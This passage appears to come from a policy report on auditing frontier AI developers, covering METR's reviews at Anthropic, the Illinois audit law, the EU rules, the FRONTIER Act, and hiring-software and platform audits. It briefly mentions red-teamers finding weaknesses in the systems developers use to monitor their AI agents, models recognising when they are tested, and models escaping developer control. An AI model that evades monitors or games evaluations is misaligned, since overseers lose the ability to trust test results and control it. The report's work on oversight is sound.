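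The paper describes METR's 2025 review of the pilot risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors worked at METR, and others worked at organisations that would probably carry out such audits, so the profession they propose would bring them work. The paper also concedes that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

Practice has since moved beyond AAL-1 in places. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic was long enough for AAL-2 and came close to the description on interviews and data, but METR answered one question and did not assess the company's safeguards in general. Other assessments have covered different parts of an AAL-2 audit. METR's *Updates* records that in early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.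 Later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. No developer seems to have had all the parts of an AAL-2 audit done together, with one lead auditor responsible for the conclusion.

The OpenAI exercise also illustrates that outside assessors are bad at checking whether weaknesses have been repaired. OpenAI reported that it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An internal audit function would keep the finding open until someone had tested the repair.

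The IIA's rule on unrestricted access already gives internal auditors, on paper, much of the access that AAL-3 requires. They could not give AAL-3 assurance to the public, because at that level somebody other than the company must pay the auditors. But if they had the skills, they could give the board similar assurance years before outside auditors are ready to.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a report on third-party assessments in 2025. Brundage and colleagues welcome it as an initial set of best practices. The Forum has no power over its members, so each developer still decides whether to have an assessment, who does it and what the assessors may see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help criminals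 or competitors, so it prefers to show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues accept the need for secrecy. Their main disagreement with the developers is that they want common rules that a company could not rewrite for each assessment.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier developers. It is funded mostly by donations from foundations and wealthy individuals, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. AISI also funds METR, and METR has a small contract with the European AI Office. Developers give METR a large amount of free model use, which it needs for its research.

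This is a much better arrangement than the usual one in financial auditing, where the company pays the auditor, but it cannot remove every conflict of interest. One member of the team that studied Anthropic's acceleration had received and declined a job offer there. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. Such conflicts will happen again because developers hire from the same small group of people who can assess them.

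METR also depends on developers for access. Bot Mutiny notes METR's admission that criticising a company's redactions could affect whether companies grant it access again. An assessor that needs no fee may still soften its criticism to keep that access. The February review suggests that METR resists this pressure, but a newer organisation with less money and a weaker reputation might not.

The developer usually chooses what an outside assessor examines. Anthropic wrote the pilot risk report and METR commented on it, so METR spent most of its effort on the arguments Anthropic had decided to make. A reviewer can still point out a danger that the developer left out.

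Anthropic's power over what METR could publish varied from one engagement to the next.

| METR's work at Anthropic | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot risk report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, calls with staff | Review before publication, which METR understood as a check for secrets | It changed nothing |
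| Test of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Company data and ten business days with the model | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact | It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after comments |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

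The veto applied to the least extensive of these assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they saw only the company's internal report and expected better terms in future. Anthropic did not use its veto, but readers of reviews published under such a right would never see one the company had blocked. The November terms were better in this respect because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

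In the 2025 review, Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR reported that they were small, that the public version marked each one, and that only those about differences between models affected its assessment. Developers could easily make this kind of check a standard term of outside reviews. Readers would then have an outsider's opinion on whether the company had hidden something for a bad reason.

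Few organisations can do this work. Nobody keeps a register of them, and Brundage and colleagues treat the shortage as one of the most urgent problems. METR's website names about two dozen technical staff besides its leaders, so the acceleration project alone occupied the equivalent of a tenth of them for eleven weeks. METR lists five reviews of developers' risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and all five concern Anthropic. It could not do the same for every frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. They have the expertise but are hardly independent, since each benefits if its rival looks unsafe and also has to expect a review in return.

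Small organisations are also easier to attack. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March thieves stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left open by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but regards both incidents as near misses. A developer that hears this will be less willing to send out its secrets and more willing to show them to assessors on its own premises.

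### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company named two other evaluators: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic and other companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

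Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand frontier models, including how a test can mislead. It also wants them to be independent, meaning they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR fits this description well. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic, but it partners with the company to help business clients adopt Claude and would benefit if those clients trusted the model more.

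Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that visitors miss, such as that an engineer who used to raise objections has stopped. They can also ask a follow-up question a week later, which is how METR found the mistake about training pressure in 2025. But the same closeness could make them as accommodating as the auditors at Wells Fargo. A rule against owning shares would not prevent this, because the influence comes from daily contact with the research team.

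An embedded evaluator is less protected than an internal auditor. Managers need the board's approval to dismiss a chief audit executive, but an evaluator working under a voluntary agreement has only the protection written into it. The withdrawn check on computing power shows how easily a company can narrow the evaluator's work.

The board could give embedded evaluators some of the same protection. The audit committee could approve the choice of evaluator and the questions, and require management to get its consent before ending the arrangement or dropping part of the work. It could also meet the evaluators without managers present and receive their report before anyone redacts it. The CAE would be the natural choice to organise this and to check six months later whether the company had fixed what the evaluators found.

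## Laws that require outside audits, and the record of audits already required

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic under a voluntary arrangement, so the company could withdraw part of the study midway. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. No other US state requires this of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

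### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule only to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the limit by splitting its training into stages.

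The revenue test misses some companies with very capable models. A start-up that had spent $3 billion training such a model but earned only $200 million would not need an audit, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about its models.

The Act deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Internal auditors might define frontier model risk more broadly. The Act's definition would exclude, for example, a chatbot that harmed thousands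 of users in separate incidents.

### What the auditor must check

The auditor must examine whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act. Most of that section concerns the developer's frontier safety framework, but it also contains other duties.

| What the developer must do | Evidence an auditor could use |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models | The published text, compared with the list in the Act |
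| Follow the framework | Release approvals, test results and records of decisions |
| Review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Earlier versions and the dates of changes |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | The release log, compared with the published reports |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The summaries and the assessments behind them |
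| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Public statements, compared with internal documents |

The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer decides that a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. This rule would have helped with the coding model that the fictional developer released as an "update", because an auditor could have compared that description with how staff had labelled each release.

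The ban on misleading statements may be the most useful part of the audit. Auditors under the Illinois Act will have the unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes, so they can find differences like the one between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. Such a difference may not break the law. The Act exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and Anthropic's public sentence was accurate.

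The auditor writes a report on whether the developer "substantially complied". It must describe and explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough authority. It must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

### A clean report on a weak framework

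The Illinois audit tests compliance, and the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. The framework must "describe" how the company approaches each of the ten subjects. A developer could set a threshold for dangerous biological help that most experts would consider far too high and still pass, as long as the auditor confirms that the threshold exists and that staff applied it.

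DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models". This could mislead readers, because the Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

The Act may even favour developers that make vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises to cancel any release that raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points or more, and another promises only that its executives will "consider" the test results. If both release a model that raises the chance by twelve points, the first faces a penalty for breaking its own rule, while the second gets a clean audit report as long as its executives met to discuss the results. However, a developer that weakens its framework must publish and justify the change, so outsiders can criticise it.

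The required assessment of internal controls comes closer to judging quality, because an auditor could report that a control is badly designed even if nobody has yet broken a rule because of it. But the auditor would still be judging whether the control makes staff follow the framework, which they can do reliably even if the framework is poor.

### Independence, access and publication

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

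The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could also sell the developer a large consulting contract. It does not require companies to change auditors periodically, and it does not create a licence or a register of qualified firms. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the US standards of that name were written for financial statements. An accounting firm can use them to select a sample or document its evidence, but not to decide whether a developer has applied a capability threshold sensibly.

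Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The developer can require them to read those materials only on its premises and can forbid notes or copies. A ban on notes would make it harder for an auditor to defend a conclusion later, so the two sides should agree before the audit where the auditor's working papers will stay and who can read them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The Act does not clearly entitle either office to the full text, because the version they can request may also be redacted.

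The Act also does not require anyone to give the report to the board. A chief audit executive (CAE) could close this gap by having the audit committee receive the full report on the day it arrives, before the company's lawyers begin to redact it.

### Penalties that cost about as much as an audit

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for failing to have an audit, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework. The Act does not let the state stop a release because of a bad audit report.

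These sums are small for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than it saved in fees. The company would probably worry more about the bad publicity.

### What internal auditors could do in 2027

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires a real one. Internal audit is the obvious team to do it, because it already has access to the records and will still be there to check that managers have fixed the problems it finds.

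At the fictional developer, the two model-risk auditors could list every duty in Section 10, with the person responsible and the record that would prove compliance, and then check one recent release against the whole list. Some duties would probably have no record. If the head of safety reviewed in conversation whether the safeguards were adequate and then signed a form, an outsider could confirm the signature but not the review. The company would have several months to start keeping minutes of such reviews.

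Next, the internal auditors could compare the public and internal versions of everything the company said about catastrophic risk that year, so that the company can correct any misleading sentence before the outside auditor finds it.

Another reason to begin early is that the Illinois Act's duties to have a framework and to retain an auditor both start on 1 January 2028. An auditor who began that January would have almost no period of compliance to examine and could say little about whether the controls had operated over time. Developers that have had to follow California's similar law since 2026 will have older records to offer, if they kept them.

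The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators or become evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A company may therefore want its lawyers to commission the trial audit. This is reasonable, but it can go wrong if the lawyers then decide who may read the results. The CAE should get written assurance that the audit committee will see all of them.

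Somebody will probably also suggest that the CAE run the whole compliance programme. The CAE should decline, because an outside auditor has less reason to rely on internal auditors who are checking their own work.

### California and New York

Two states passed similar laws before Illinois did. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template for all three laws, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for most of these reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

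Neither California nor New York requires an audit. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, and an early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to retain an outside auditor annually, but legislators removed both clauses. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for an audit requirement in both states, and that Illinois's delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise the state will need.

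A developer in California must still describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The programme it describes can be ambitious or very modest. If the developer promises an outside review and doesn't hold one, it has broken its framework, but the attorney general would have to learn of this from a whistleblower, an investigation or the company itself. In Illinois, an auditor will check for such breaches every year.

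### Outside evaluation in the European Union

Unlike the Illinois rules, which focus on the company, the EU rules focus on the model. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate those models, protect them from theft, reduce their systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act itself allows developers to do the evaluations without outside evaluators.

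The voluntary Code of Practice goes further. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has looked properly for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

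The shortage of evaluators makes that exception important. A developer releasing a model every seven weeks might truthfully report that every suitable evaluator was busy. But a company that gives evaluators only a month's notice of a release is partly responsible for the shortage it reports.

The Code's outside evaluators measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They do not have to examine whether the board received the results or whether staff followed the framework. Those checks are closer to the internal assurance in Commitment 8. An Illinois auditor and a European evaluator could therefore examine the same release using entirely different evidence, and a developer operating in both places would need both.

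The European AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model for this purpose. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be about $600 million.

Cooley compares the Illinois audit with the EU's "conformity assessments" for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The resemblance is limited because providers can assess many of these systems themselves.

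### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a judgement on whether the safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois law lacks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It defines two groups of developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
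|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who examines it | An independent third party | The same, and also a licensed verifier |
| What they judge | Whether it followed its framework | Also whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months for the adequacy assessment |

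Because the bill counts spending, it would cover the start-up that the Illinois audit rule misses. The terms of the yearly compliance audit are otherwise close to those in Illinois, often word for word. Unlike the Illinois rule, though, the bill would give auditors a right of access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials. An auditor could then insist on interviewing the engineer who did not read the approvals, which is harder under the Illinois wording.

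The licensed verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would have a much harder job. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them after examining their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. The verifiers could subcontract specialist work but would remain fully responsible for it.

A verifier's report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any weakness, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether those corrections are enough. The developer would send the government a full response within 30 days of the original report. Sensibly, a verifier that later learned a favourable finding was no longer valid would have seven days to say so.

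If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Auditors in Illinois have no comparable way to stop a release.

### The bill's standard of adequacy

Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is a reasonable definition, but auditing against it would require figures for those probabilities and sizes, which nobody has.

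Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, and the catastrophe it might cause would do $10 trillion of damage. If the yearly chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model easily passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected damage is $25 billion and it fails. A verifier would have to distinguish these probabilities for an event that has never happened. The tests would be too small to measure rare failures, and the model might recognise that it was being tested, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite verdicts. A more valuable product could also carry a greater risk of disaster and still pass.

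The verifiers would probably rely on whatever minimum requirements the Under Secretary wrote. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write them, which is very little time because the field has not agreed on how to test for a biological-weapons capability.

Verifiers would have a strong reason to find problems. They could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient correction. But the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, firms might be unwilling to do the work or unable to get insurance. Immunity this broad, though, leaves the loss of a licence as almost the only penalty for a poor audit, and a government with only two or three licensed verifiers might be reluctant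 to revoke a licence.

The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill seems to be written with this problem in mind, since it would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the industry.

### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues that the bill concerns only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, not smaller firms, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. A developer has commercial reasons to prefer one national rule to several state rules, though this doesn't make the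 proposal a bad one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also published a supportive analysis that singles out the emergency power as unique.

Some opponents want less regulation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues for light-touch rules and points out that any bill might have to survive a presidential veto. Others object mainly to what the bill would do to state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed overriding some of those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override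 made it worse than nothing as written.

The draft already provided for licensed verifiers. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license them, and they would check both compliance and adequacy at all large developers. The July bill limits the adequacy assessment to the very largest developers.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and shows the bill waiting in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Bills expire when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce this one in 2027, when Democrats will control the House.

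### Attempts to override state laws

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could cancel the Illinois audits before they begin. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

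Trahan has since changed position. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. The more protective law would not always be obvious. The Illinois auditor checks more duties than the federal compliance auditor, including the ban on misleading statements, but the federal bill adds a judgement on adequacy. A court might have to compare the two laws clause by clause.

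The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new federal law. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made some federal broadband money unavailable to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement in which it claims that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replies that neither the president nor the agency has the power to cancel a state law.

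No court had settled the question by late November. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI were pending, so the threat of a federal challenge may weaken state laws even without a ruling. A developer that stops preparing for the Illinois law would still be taking a risk, because that law, the FRONTIER Act and its likely successor all include a yearly outside audit. The Illinois law also has a procedure for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal law whose audit requirements are at least as strict.

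### New York City's hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required audits of AI used in hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to score or rank candidates must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the software.

The audit consists mostly of calculating "impact ratios" for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. If the software selects 20% of men and 10% of women, the impact ratio for women is 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5. This is a much clearer criterion than any in frontier safety, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may face claims under older laws against discrimination.

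In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because the rules cover only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that has hired people with an unaudited algorithm from one that reads every application. An employer with bad results also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, because publishing them could invite a lawsuit.

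Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and reached a similar conclusion. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software vendors and auditors decided both themselves. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from the companies.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received two. Candidates rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, so they rarely know they have a reason to complain. Those who tried might not have got through. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right place.

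The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases, so most of the difference must have come from how carefully each group looked and what it knew to look for.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a better comparison for frontier AI, because it applies to a small number of very large companies and covers how they manage risk. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. They must also pay an outside auditor to check their compliance every year.

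The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. The auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audit's subject in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the following 12. After ten consecutive years with the same audit firm, the company must switch to another. The auditor's fees may not depend on the result.

Accounting firms did much of the work in the first round of audits, and the reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google's services and Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller company that specialises in assessing AI. EY also audits the accounts of Alphabet and Meta, so it already had a large business relationship with each.

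Auditors can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. A negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative, so several services received a negative overall opinion even though their auditors found that they met most of their obligations. The overall opinion alone therefore does not show whether a platform had one faulty form or ignored the law. The Illinois standard, "substantially complied," avoids this problem but allows an auditor to overlook a serious failure at a company that otherwise complies.

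The auditors had trouble with the criteria because the law uses words such as "timely", "diligent" and "effective" without defining them. According to the audit reports, in many places the platforms supplied their own definitions or benchmarks, and the auditors tested them against those. A platform that defines "timely" as five days and responds in four would pass. An auditor can reject an unreasonable definition but needs some basis for doing so, and in the first year there were no earlier audits to compare with.

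Goodman and Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), written for the German Marshall Fund, that audits without clear standards can give false assurance and make harmful practices look respectable. The first audit reports partly support this warning. But they also documented many specific failures, and the companies had to respond to the recommendations in writing, which they would not otherwise have done.

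The European Commission can enforce the law without the auditors. In December 2025, after its own investigation, it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform that has seen the Commission impose a fine has more reason to take an audit finding seriously than an employer in New York City, where the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

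### What frontier AI can learn from these audits

An audit law needs to make it hard for companies to exempt themselves. Most employers in New York City could publish nothing because they decided for themselves whether the law covered them. Illinois's law is better because it defines large developers by computing power and revenue, and the state will publish a list of those that have registered, so anyone can see if a well-known developer is missing. Companies there still make smaller decisions, such as whether a modification is "substantial", and auditors should concentrate on those.

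Auditors also need criteria that the audited company did not write. The platforms defined vague terms themselves, and frontier developers will write their entire frameworks. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act would help. In Illinois, auditors could at least list every important term the developer defined and compare its definitions with those of other developers. After a few years of published reports, a developer with unusually lenient definitions would stand out.

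Someone in government has to read the reports and be able to tell what is missing. The two reviews of the same 32 companies in New York show a problem that Illinois could also have. Illinois has given the job to its emergency management agency and its attorney general, and neither is likely to have many people who can recognise a bad dangerous-capability evaluation. The agency can charge developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it should be able to afford to hire some.

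In all of these cases the audited company can choose and pay its auditor directly, or let a supplier do so. Illinois already collects fees from developers in proportion to their share of the costs. It could change the law to pay auditors from the same fund and assign them to developers itself, so that auditors would not fear losing a customer. But the state would then have to find enough qualified auditors, and if it chose badly, every developer would get a bad audit.

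Audits of frontier AI developers differ in some important ways from audits of hiring software and online platforms. An auditor of hiring software can count thousands of real decisions, and a biased tool produces evidence of its bias every day. Researchers and users can see many of a social network's problems without the company's help, so they may expose an overly generous audit within weeks. A developer with inadequate safeguards against biological weapons may have years of clean reports and no visible failures before the one the audits were meant to prevent. Outsiders also cannot inspect the most important evidence, because publishing it could help an attacker. Weak audits of hiring software have left some candidates unprotected, but people could discover the weakness by looking at websites. Nobody could discover weak audits of a frontier developer that way, so more depends on the few people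 allowed inside, including the company's own auditors.
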